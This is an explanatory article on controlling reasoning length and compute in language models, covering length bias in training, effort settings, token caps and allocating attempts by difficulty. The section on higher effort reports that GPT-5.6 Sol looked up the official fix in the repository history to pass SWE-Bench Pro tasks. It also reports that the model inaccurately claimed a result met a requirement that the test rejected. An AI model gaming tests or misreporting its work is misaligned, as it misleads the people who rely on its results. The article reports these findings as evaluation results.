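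This reward penalizes a long response only when it reaches the length limit used in training, because a response that reaches the limit usually has no answer to reward.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. Over about 8,000 training steps, the model's average response grew from a few hundred tokens to roughly 10,000, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The number of active parameters stayed the same, so a typical response came to need more than ten times as much compute.

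Much of this growth probably happened because longer responses were right more often, but a flaw in the training method may cause some of the growth in models of this kind.

### How training favoured long wrong answers

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of responses. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, is positive for responses that beat the average and negative for those below it. Training makes the tokens in the better responses more likely and the tokens in the worse ones less likely.

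The original method also divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token gets a weight of

**advantage / number of tokens in the response.**

Suppose the model writes four responses, and two are right. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right response has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
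|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Right, long | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Wrong, short | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 10,000 | −1 | −0.0001 |

The two wrong responses get the same total penalty, but the long one has ten times as many tokens, so training discourages each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, dividing by length favours the short one. A model trained this way learns to write short correct responses and long incorrect ones.

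Zichen Liu and colleagues pointed out this flaw in March 2025. They divided by a constant instead of by the response's length, so each token in a wrong response gets the same penalty whether the response is short or long. Wrong responses then grew less, and accuracy stayed about the same. They also dropped the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

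DAPO, a method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published the same month, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. This also gives every token equal weight, yet DAPO's responses still grew longer during training, so the flaw can't be the only cause of growth. The flaw's role in DeepSeek-R1-Zero is uncertain, because the formula in the DeepSeek-R1 paper doesn't include the division by length. In models trained with that division, the flaw also helps explain why wrong responses tend to be longer than right ones to the same question.

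Training software can also bias a model toward shorter responses. The system behind *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* starts training on responses as they finish, without waiting for the slowest. Short responses finish first and dominate the early batches, so DeepSeek's engineers discard some of the short ones to keep the model from learning to write too little.

### Making tokens costly

The most direct way to shorten reasoning is to subtract a small amount from the reward for each token. If the penalty is 0.00001 per token, a 20,000-token response loses 0.2. Another 1,000 tokens then increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point.

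This ties length to the benefit of further reasoning rather than to difficulty. A moderately hard problem may benefit from 10,000 tokens of reasoning, but a problem the model has no chance of solving benefits from none, so the best response to it is as short as the best response to a trivial one. The model still has to learn to recognise problems it can't solve, and the coding agents that kept searching on tasks they never solved had evidently not learned to do so.

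*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) discourages unnecessary tokens without a per-token penalty. In training, the model gets several problems at once and answers them in order within one shared token budget. Any problem it doesn't reach scores zero. Suppose four problems share 8,000 tokens and solving them takes the full budget. Writing 500 unnecessary tokens on the first problem then pushes the last answer past the limit. If the model would have solved that last problem 60% of the time, it loses an average of 0.6 correct answers out of four, which lowers the reward by 0.15. If the four problems together need only 5,000 tokens, the same 500 tokens don't affect the reward. A fixed per-token penalty would lower the reward in both cases, and it would apply to useful tokens as well.

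When Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, a model from early 2026, it gave each problem a separate length budget based on the lengths of the model's own correct responses to that problem. It applied the budget only if the model already solved the problem often enough. Training alternated between phases with these budgets and phases in which the model could write up to the full limit, so that it would not forget how to use long reasoning. Moonshot reported 25 to 30% fewer output tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Of these methods, this one comes closest to training on what each problem needs, although the budget still depends on how wordy the model's correct responses were.

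### Setting the length from outside

Early in 2025, researchers also looked for ways to let the user choose the length. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used a method called budget forcing in s1, a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained to reason with just 1,000 examples. The software shortens the reasoning by inserting the token that ends it, which forces the model to answer. It lengthens the reasoning by blocking that token and adding the word "Wait", after which the model often checks what it has written.

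Forcing s1 to keep reasoning raised its accuracy on the 30-problem 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers. Blocking the end token too many times sent the model into repetitive loops.

L1, which Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck published in March 2025, learned to follow an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens". Its reward was

**correct − 0.0003 × |target − length|,**

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction cost 0.3. After training with targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens, the model came within about 3% of the target on average in mathematics, though it was less precise in other subjects.

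An exact length target makes compute easy to predict, but it removes the link with difficulty, because a model given a target of 2,000 tokens writes that many whether the problem is easy or hard. The user has to know how much reasoning the problem needs. A second version of L1 treats the target as a maximum, so the model can stop early.

Alibaba's Qwen3, a widely used family of models released in April 2025, lets users set a budget for reasoning. If the reasoning reaches that budget, the software interrupts it by inserting a statement that time is limited and the model must answer now, then closes the reasoning. The Qwen team had not trained the models on interrupted reasoning, but after training them to answer both with and without reasoning, the team found that they could also answer from incomplete reasoning.

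### How effort settings work

Most developers now offer named effort levels instead of exact lengths. According to Raschka, each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has about five or six levels.

The setting can be just a few words in the prompt. With gpt-oss-120b, the software adds a line such as "Reasoning: low" to the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. OpenAI trained the model to write longer reasoning on average when "low" is replaced with "medium" or "high". The setting affects compute only by changing the number of tokens.

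DeepSeek has published two ways of training such settings. For *DeepSeek-V4*, it trained separate specialist models for three modes: one without reasoning, one with ordinary reasoning and one with as much reasoning as possible. Each mode had its own length penalty and context window during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model by distillation. In this step, the merged model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the appropriate specialist, so it also learns when each specialist tends to stop. In the highest mode, the software adds an instruction to use "absolute maximum" effort and to write down every step and rejected idea.

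Kimi K3 also has an effort setting. Moonshot AI's *Use reasoning effort* lists three levels, "low", "high" and "max", and the default is "max". Developers who don't change the setting therefore get the longest reasoning for every question, including the easy ones.

### An exponential price

For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek trained a single model to follow a number. The system prompt gives an effort level E between 1 and 100, and the reward for a response with ℓ reasoning tokens falls by

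**min { C, k₀ e^(−(E − E₀)/τ) × ℓ/ℓ₀ }.**

Here ℓ₀ is a reference length, E₀ is the lowest effort level in training and k₀ sets the penalty per token at that level. This penalty falls exponentially as effort rises, at a rate that depends on τ, and C is the largest possible total deduction. Training compares a response only with others to the same question at the same effort level, so a long response at high effort isn't at a disadvantage against a short one at low effort.

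With made-up values of k₀ = 0.5, ℓ₀ = 10,000, E₀ = 25 and τ = 25, a 10,000-token response loses 0.5 at effort 25, 0.18 at effort 50, 0.07 at effort 75 and 0.025 at effort 100.

The exponential makes each step on the scale add about the same number of tokens. Suppose p(ℓ) is the chance of solving a problem after ℓ reasoning tokens. The model should stop when the gain from one more token, p′(ℓ), equals the token's price. If the gain itself shrinks exponentially, as p′(ℓ) = a e^(−ℓ/s), then setting it equal to the price gives a best length of

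**s × [ ln(aℓ₀/k₀) + (E − E₀)/τ ] tokens.**

This is linear in E. If s is 5,000 tokens and τ is 25, raising the effort from 50 to 75 adds 5,000 tokens, and so does raising it from 75 to 100.

The value of s is large for problems on which further reasoning keeps helping for a long time, so the same increase in effort should add more tokens on those problems. This is consistent with DeepSeek's measurements. When effort rose from 25 to 100, the average response grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on the 2026 AIME, and from 29,100 to 86,100 on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder competition problems.

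In these figures, the effort setting also affects length less than the problems do. The model wrote two and a half times as much on the hard set at effort 25 as on the AIME at effort 100. Across the eight sets of problems that DeepSeek tested, raising the effort from 25 to 100 multiplied the length by only 2.0 to 3.1.

The derivation is a simplification, and DeepSeek doesn't claim that real lengths must follow a straight line. One gap is that the penalty stops growing once it reaches its maximum, C, so it doesn't discourage a model from continuing an attempt that is already very long. In agents, length also depends on the software around the model. On a set of programming tasks, raising the effort added far fewer tokens when the model ran in Claude Code than in DeepSeek's own software.

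Thinking Machines trained a similar control into Inkling, a model with 41 billion active parameters released in 2026. During reinforcement learning, it varied both the effort level in the system message and the penalty per token. The reasoning became terser over time and dropped many grammatically required words, although style was not part of the reward. A token penalty can therefore shorten reasoning without removing any steps, so two models can use very different numbers of tokens for the same chain of thought.

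### One prompt at six effort levels

To measure how reasoning-effort settings affect a single request, the programmer Simon Willison asked several OpenAI models for the same picture in SVG, a format that describes images as code. He published the token counts in *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*. The table gives the output tokens for three of the models.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
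|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not available | 1,961 | 1,176 |
| Low | 1,906 | 2,772 | 1,258 |
| Medium | 2,560 | 3,511 | 2,089 |
| High | 3,671 | 3,454 | 4,098 |
| Xhigh | 6,766 | 8,033 | 7,072 |
| Max | 12,638 | 16,180 | 13,040 |

Given the same 16-token prompt, GPT-6 Astra produced 1,906 tokens at low effort and 12,638 at max, and the price rose from about 10 cents to 63, although the request was no more difficult. The prompt was too short to add much work, so compute must have risen by a factor of at least 6.6, assuming the effort setting doesn't change the work per token.

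The token counts include the code for the picture. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,961 tokens with reasoning turned off, so the picture's code is probably much of the output at low effort. The reasoning alone must therefore have grown by a larger factor than the total.

Sol also wrote slightly more at medium than at high. This difference is probably chance, because Willison's table has one response per setting and the same model's reasoning token count can vary severalfold between answers to the same question. The much larger jump from high to max appears in all three models.

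### What a user can change

The user's controls affect two variables in the compute formula 2N(P + R) + 2Ld(P + R)², where P is the number of prompt tokens and R is the number of output tokens.

| Control | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| Effort setting | Raises or lowers R on average; in agents, it can also change the number of turns |
| Adaptive thinking | Reduces R to little more than the answer when the model skips its reasoning |
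| Token cap | Sets a maximum for R |
| Instruction to be brief | Usually lowers R and adds a few tokens to P |
| Number of samples, k | Replaces R with kR in the first term |
| Prompt trimming | Lowers P |

None of these controls changes N, L or d, which are fixed for a given model. A service can change those too by routing questions to different models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

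### How effort settings fail

An effort setting is a request that the model may not follow on a particular question. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* describes a scale for Inkling that runs from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Higher values generally encourage more reasoning but don't guarantee a longer or more accurate response, and a value of 0 doesn't rule out reasoning. Hu and Wang found that gpt-oss's effort setting hardly affected the length of its reasoning on simple arithmetic.

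Changing the reasoning setting partway through a conversation can also increase compute. In July 2026, when Kimi K3 had only one reasoning level, Moonshot AI warned that switching between future levels might invalidate the prompt cache. The model would then have to process the earlier conversation again, so a lower setting meant to save tokens could raise the compute for that turn.

### Letting the model skip its reasoning

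With adaptive thinking, the model chooses for each request whether to reason, and often how much. Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to replace budgets that developers had to set themselves.

A single token can determine whether a model reasons before answering. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, used models that open their reasoning with a special marker. The model goes on to reason if the next token is a single line break, but closes the reasoning at once and answers if it is a double line break. For each training problem, they generated equal numbers of both kinds of response and checked how many of each were correct. They then trained only the choice of that first token, with a slight preference for skipping the reasoning. Because training ignored later tokens, it took about 2% of the compute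 of earlier methods.

Before this training, the model's probability for the double line break could already identify some easy problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 83.6% right when it always reasoned. With a strict threshold on that probability, it skipped reasoning on 62 problems, about one in eight, and got 83.8% right. With a looser threshold, it skipped reasoning on 155 problems, and accuracy fell to 82.2%.

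The weakness of this method is that the model makes the choice in a single forward pass, when it has only read the question. That is enough to recognise a familiar kind of easy problem, but some hard problems look easy until the model starts working on them.

### What happens at a token cap

A cap is the only control that guarantees a maximum for R. But it can cut off the answer, because the reasoning comes first and may use up the allowance. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that this can happen before the model writes any visible text, and that the user still pays for the tokens. It recommends allowing at least 25,000 output tokens when first trying a reasoning model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 quickstart* gives a default cap of 131,072 tokens, which developers can raise to 1,048,576.

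*Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) shows how badly a cap on response length can distort a model's results. Qwen3.5-2B, a small reasoning model, could write up to 34,000 tokens on each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. It reached the cap on 86.7% of the problems, and these responses counted as wrong. Its accuracy was 13.3%, so every response it finished was correct. The capped responses used the most compute but produced no answers, so we can infer little from the score about how many of those problems the model could have solved without the cap.

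A cap also hides the link between length and difficulty. If a model reaches the cap on most problems in two sets, its reasoning will average about the same length on both, even if one set would have taken far more reasoning without the cap.

Effort and caps work separately, so a developer who raises the effort without raising the cap may get more unfinished answers. Interrupting the reasoning, as Qwen3 does, avoids this by saving some tokens for an answer, though the model may have to answer before it finishes reasoning.

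Raising a reasoning budget that a model rarely reaches has little effect on how much it writes. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote a median of 420 tokens per turn with a budget of 32,000 reasoning tokens per request, and 387 with a budget of 4,000. The study therefore treated the results from the two settings as repeated samples of the same model rather than a comparison of effort levels.

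### How the wording of a prompt changes length

Asking a model to be brief takes almost no extra compute, but it may shorten responses only a little, as it did with GPT-4o on MATH-500. With a reasoning model, it may shorten the visible answer while the hidden reasoning stays long. OpenAI's software has a separate "verbosity" setting for the length of the answer.

Wording can also make reasoning much longer by accident. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) gave Kimi K3 six programming tasks with several versions of the prompt. With the plain version, the model wrote a median of 55 reasoning tokens. Asking it to consider multiple approaches made its reasoning about 17 times as long, and asking it to think deeply made it about 15 times as long. All 72 runs succeeded, including those with the plain prompt, so the extra reasoning could not have improved the success rate.

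The factors are large partly because the baseline of 55 tokens is so small. Two older Kimi models wrote medians of 351 and 195 tokens with the plain prompt, and asking for multiple approaches added fewer tokens to K3's reasoning than to theirs. On easy tasks like these, a habitual phrase such as "think carefully" can still change the length of the reasoning more than a step in the effort setting does.

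### More samples and shorter prompts

A user can also ask for several independent responses and choose among them. If the server processes the prompt once and writes k responses of R tokens each, the total is

**2N(P + kR) + 2Ld[P² + k(2PR + R²)] FLOPs.**

For Llama 3 70B, ten responses of 10,000 tokens to a 1,000-token prompt take about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. A single response of 100,000 tokens would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ if the model could write one that long. The weights require the same amount of compute in both cases, but attention requires far less with ten responses, because tokens in one response never attend to the other nine responses. For the same reason, no response can build on the others, so ten samples don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps than one. The user also needs a way to pick out a correct response, and if the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts,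 a majority vote will choose that mistake. Some services limit the number of responses per request. Kimi K3 returns only one, so the user has to send the prompt again for each sample.

Trimming the prompt can save more compute than any change to the reasoning when the prompt is long and the answer is short. On Llama 3 70B, cutting a 100,000-token document to the relevant 10,000 tokens reduces the compute for a ten-token answer by a factor of about 18. However, trimming may remove a passage needed for the answer. It can also increase compute in a long conversation, because deleting text near the beginning prevents the server from using its cache for everything after it.

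## How should compute be divided among questions?

Someone with a limited number of tokens for several questions should spend the next ones where they raise the expected score most. If a question is worth v points and another c tokens would raise the chance of solving it by Δ, those tokens add vΔ/c expected points each, on average. The question with the highest vΔ/c should get the next tokens, and it is often not the hardest one.

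Suppose a model solves one question with probability 0.9 on each attempt and another with probability 0.2. It can make ten attempts across the two questions, each using the same number of tokens, and a checker picks out any correct answer. If each attempt at a question independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the nth attempt adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to that probability.

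| Attempt | Gain on the easier question | Gain on the harder question |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 2nd | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| 3rd | 0.009 | 0.128 |
| 5th | 0.0001 | 0.082 |
| 8th | almost 0 | 0.042 |

Five attempts at each question yield 1.67 correct answers on average. Two attempts at the easier question and eight at the harder one yield 1.82, more than any other split chosen in advance. If the checker runs after every attempt, the user can raise the average to 1.86 by repeating the easier question until the model solves it, then using the remaining attempts on the harder one.

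A third question that the model cannot solve should get no attempts. If only ten attempts are available, a question with a 1% chance of being solved per attempt should also get none, because even its first attempt would add only 0.01 to the expected number of questions solved.

Attempts at hard questions also tend to be longer. An attempt at the harder question might take ten times as many tokens as an attempt at the easier one. The first attempt at the harder question would then add only 0.02 for every tenth of its tokens, so a second attempt at the easier question should come first.

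A fixed penalty per token, like the one in DeepSeek's training for effort levels, can produce the same division without comparing questions directly, because the last token used on each question then adds about the same benefit. But the model, or the software around it, has to estimate how much further reasoning would help.

### Predicting which questions will benefit

Much of the work on dividing compute by difficulty goes back to *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, a 2024 study by Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025). They had a version of Google's PaLM 2 attempt each MATH problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five levels by how often it succeeded. These levels predicted the benefit of extra compute better than MATH's own difficulty labels.

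Snell and colleagues then chose the best way to use a given number of samples at each difficulty level. On easier problems, the model did better when it revised its answer repeatedly. On harder problems, it did better with more independent attempts or a search through partial solutions. Choosing the method by difficulty used about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the same accuracy by picking the best of many independent attempts. On the hardest problems, extra compute helped little with any method.

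The savings exclude the compute used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem. Someone who can run that many attempts has little need to ration them. Snell and colleagues also estimated difficulty without an answer key, by having another model score the attempts, but this required just as many.

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, avoided that extra computation by predicting how much each question would benefit from more attempts before the model writes anything. In one version, a small network uses the language model's internal state after it has processed the question to estimate the chance that one attempt will succeed. The software then assigns attempts one at a time to the question with the largest predicted gain, and some questions may get none.

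On mathematics problems, with an average budget of eight or more attempts per problem, this method matched the results of an even split with 25 to 50% less compute. An attempt counted as a success if it matched the answer key, so the result doesn't show that a user could pick out the correct attempts. On ordinary chat messages, the method saved at most 10% of the compute.

On programming problems, the method did worse than an even split when the budget was large. The model could never solve about half of these problems, and small prediction errors on them wasted many attempts. Suppose the example above includes a third question that is impossible, but the predictor gives each attempt a 1% chance of solving it. The rule gives this question none of the first 16 attempts but all of the next 11, because each one still appears to add about 0.01 to the chance of solving it. Damani and colleagues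 avoided this by grouping questions with similar predictions and setting one budget for each group from results on earlier questions.

### Adjusting the budget during the work

A prediction made before the model starts can miss difficulties that appear only later. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, therefore update the estimate as the model works. Their method, developed at MIT and IBM, uses a process reward model, a separate model that scores partial solutions. If the estimated chance of success per attempt is p and the target is to have at least one correct attempt with probability C, the number of attempts needed is

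**log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.**

With a target of 99%, a question with p = 0.9 gets two attempts and one with p = 0.2 gets 21. A question with p = 0.01 would need 459, but the main tests allowed at most 64.

This formula is meant to give every question the same chance of success, not to maximize the total number of correct answers. It therefore gives the most compute to the hardest questions, including impossible ones. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too optimistic and suggest that a system could instead answer "I don't know" or pass such questions to a stronger model.

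Existing process reward models greatly overestimated the chance of success. With their original scores, the method made only about one attempt per question, so it was no more accurate than a single attempt. Park and colleagues retrained the models to give a cautious estimate, which the true chance of success should exceed in about nine cases out of ten.

With the retrained scorer, the method used 23 to 64% of the 64 available attempts on MATH-500, depending on the model. For example, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 79.9% of the problems with one attempt, 83.7% with an average of 15, and 85.4% with all 64. On the harder AIME problems, the method used 91 to 100% of the attempts, so it saved little. AIME accuracy rose or fell by several points even though the number of attempts barely changed, which suggests that those changes are mostly noise.

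The method saved more compute on AIME when it could adjust the search after every step. In beam search, the model extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best ones. If one looks promising, the method can reduce the number of alternatives it explores. Two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 needed 36 to 52% of the usual compute and solved more problems than with a fixed budget. MIT News' *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems* puts the overall saving at up to half the computation at similar accuracy.

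Training can also teach a model to divide its tokens by difficulty without a separate scorer. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, first had a reference model attempt each training problem several times and recorded its success rate s and average length τ. During training, a correct answer earned a bonus. A direct answer kept the whole bonus, while an answer with ℓ tokens of reasoning kept a share of about

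**e^(−0.9sℓ/τ).**

On a problem the reference model always solves, a response of average length keeps 41% of the bonus and one twice as long keeps 17%. On a problem it solves one time in ten, the shares are 91% and 84%. Long reasoning therefore reduces the bonus much less on problems the reference model rarely solves.

Shim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way. On MATH-500, it produced reasoning for about a fifth of the easiest problems and more than 70% of the hardest. Its average response on the easiest level fell from 1,199 tokens to 619. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, while its responses became 28% shorter.

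The AIME result may have little to do with dividing compute by difficulty. DeepScaleR-Preview, which started from the same model and trained on the same problems without this bonus, solved 58% with even shorter responses (8,473 tokens, against 10,236 for the new method). But on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems with altered wording, the new method matched DeepScaleR-Preview's accuracy with 23% fewer tokens. A larger version of the model (7 billion parameters) wrote less on MATH-500 but more on AIME.

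*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shorten a model's responses without retraining it. After each reasoning step, a simple formula uses the model's internal state to estimate how much more the model is likely to write. When the estimate is low, the software reduces the probability of words that begin another round of checking. On six sets of mathematics problems, this shortened the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model by 16 to 39% without lowering accuracy. However, the formula predicts how much more the model would write if left alone, not how much further reasoning would help. For example, a model that is repeating the same reasoning may go on to write much more without improving its answer.

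### One budget for a whole exam

These methods mostly rely on outside software or special training to divide the compute. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models can divide it themselves. They gave seven models mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions and a single token budget for all the reasoning. The models saw every question and its point value at the start and could answer in any order. Five of the seven were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

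The table shows how strongly the number of tokens used on a question correlated with three of its features, averaged over the models. The correlation with difficulty adjusts for position, and vice versa. The last row compares each model's score with its score when it answered every question separately with an equal share of the budget.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
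| Tokens and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Score compared with separate equal budgets | +2.6 points | −0.4 points | −5.0 points |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and wrote less on later ones. They wrote more on harder questions, but less consistently in longer exams. Fan and colleagues conclude that difficulty affects effort only once a model is working on a question. Running out of tokens probably explains part of the drop in consistency, since difficulty can't affect how much a model writes on a question it never reaches. In the 20-question exams, the open models wrote nothing on half of the questions on average.

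To see whether the models chose the right questions, Fan and colleagues also had them solve each one alone with up to 40,960 tokens. This showed roughly how many tokens each question took and which ones a model could solve. In the ten-question exams, the questions the models worked on overlapped with those offering the most points per token no more than a random selection would. The models used 32% of their reasoning on questions that they also got wrong with the larger token limit. These failures suggest that the models allocated their reasoning poorly, although one failure doesn't prove that a question was impossible for the model.

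The effect of working through the questions in order depends on how they are arranged. When the easiest questions came first and were worth the most points, working in order was close to the best strategy. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, the two DeepSeek models still largely worked in order and scored 16 to 19 points lower.

Telling the models to plan their budget helped them cover more of the exam. In the 20-question exams, the open models did substantial work on 54% of the questions, up from 40%. But the models didn't give point values more weight. The same patterns appeared on programming questions, which the models worked through in almost exactly the order they were listed.

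Every model scored lower on the 20-question exams when the questions shared a budget, so a user with twenty questions may do better by sending them separately with equal limits. Separate requests also prevent one question from distracting the model from another, so poor division of the budget doesn't explain all of the five-point difference. Training with a shared budget, as in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, could reduce the problem.

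### What higher effort buys

For most users, the effort setting is the main way to divide compute among tasks. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested it in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* on eight recent models: three sizes of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used two question sets, the 2026 AIME and GPQA Diamond, and two sets of agent tasks. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, and the SWE-Bench Pro sample has 44 problems in real code repositories.

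These are the success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, as percentages.

| Effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 65.9 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

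Most of the benefit on AIME and GPQA came from moving from no reasoning to low effort. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found similarly small gains at the highest effort settings for other models. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from high to xhigh added 0.3 percentage points on GPQA, and raising GPT-5.2's effort from medium to xhigh lowered its score on a set of programming problems by half a point.

The original version of SWE-Bench Pro included the later history of each repository, where an agent could find the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at this fix on 16% of the problems at low effort and 75% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate was the same at xhigh as at low, so part of the apparent benefit of higher effort had come from looking up the fix.

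To measure wasted compute, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. More typical increases from low to xhigh were 2.5-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3-fold for Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench.

Higher effort raised agents' costs in two ways. They reasoned longer in each turn, and they took more turns, rereading the history each time. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for these tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and its number of turns from about 15 to 28. Agents used some of the extra turns for checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both ends of the effort scale, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

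Turning reasoning off could cost more than using low effort. On the tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three models, averaged 21.5 turns without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. An agent that doesn't plan may need more trial and error. The run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much, because rereading the history added far more to the cost than skipping the reasoning tokens saved.

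### Did higher effort lose tasks?

Models sometimes failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at a lower setting. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new tasks when it went from high to xhigh, but failed eight that it had solved at high. On GPQA, a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium than at low, but at medium it got all four attempts wrong on five questions it had solved at low.

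These losses could be due to chance, so they don't show that higher effort makes a model worse at particular tasks. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, to limit the cost. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at both settings would lose about 14 tasks between the two runs, and gain about as many, by chance alone. In a separate test with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such losses were about as frequent as chance would predict.

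The increases in cost are better established, because they appeared in many models and the AIME and GPQA figures average several attempts per question. But a single run at the highest setting can still fail by chance on a task that a cheaper setting would have solved.

### Starting low

The models were also poor at choosing their own effort. When Sun and colleagues let them pick a setting after reading only the task description, the results were not consistently better than a random choice. The exam results also suggest this. Yet Damani and colleagues could predict success fairly well from a model's internal state. A model may therefore contain useful information about difficulty that it doesn't use when choosing its effort, although the two studies used very different models and tasks.

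Sun and colleagues got better results from a simple rule they call naive laddering. The model first tries the problem at the lowest effort with reasoning on, and tries again at the highest effort only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. Compared with always using the highest effort, this lowered the median cost by 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, and success rates were the same or higher for every model.

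The higher success rates are less impressive than they seem, because with a perfect checker a second attempt can only add successes. Laddering should therefore do at least as well as one attempt at the highest effort. A fairer comparison would also allow a second attempt at the highest effort, or several at the lowest. The savings are more informative, because they occur even though laddering sometimes makes two attempts.

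Laddering, which means trying every task at low effort and retrying the failures at high effort, saves money when the low-effort attempts cost less in total than the high-effort attempts they make unnecessary. If every task costs the same and low effort is a third of the price of high effort, laddering saves money only when low effort solves more than a third of the tasks. It costs 73% as much as always using high effort if low effort solves 60% of the tasks, and 103% as much if it solves 30%.

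On Terminal-Bench, laddering raised the success rate of all eight models but reduced the cost for only four. The last column adds the value of the user's waiting time, at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour.

| Model | Change in the bill | Change including waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
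| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

The waiting-time figures are calculated as if the user does nothing else while the model writes, so they are probably too high for people who leave agents running in the background. They also leave out the time tools take to run.

Laddering depends most of all on a reliable checker. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the user never makes the second attempt. A programmer may have good tests, but the AIME and GPQA checks used the answer key, which someone with a real question doesn't have. An agent's own checks are not a safe substitute. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest effort that its result met a numerical requirement, but the official test rejected that result and accepted the one from the low-effort run.

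### Is effort a ceiling or a multiplier?

Sun and colleagues conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a ceiling, whereas Hu and Wang had concluded that it works as a ceiling for gpt-oss. The difference matters for easy questions. Suppose a model at low effort writes 200 tokens on an easy question and 2,000 on a hard one.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
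| Low effort | 200 | 2,000 |
| High effort as a multiplier of five | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| High effort as a ceiling raised from 2,000 to 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 |

A developer can leave the effort setting on high without paying more for easy questions if the setting only limits how much compute the model can use, but if it multiplies the compute used, the developer pays more for every question.

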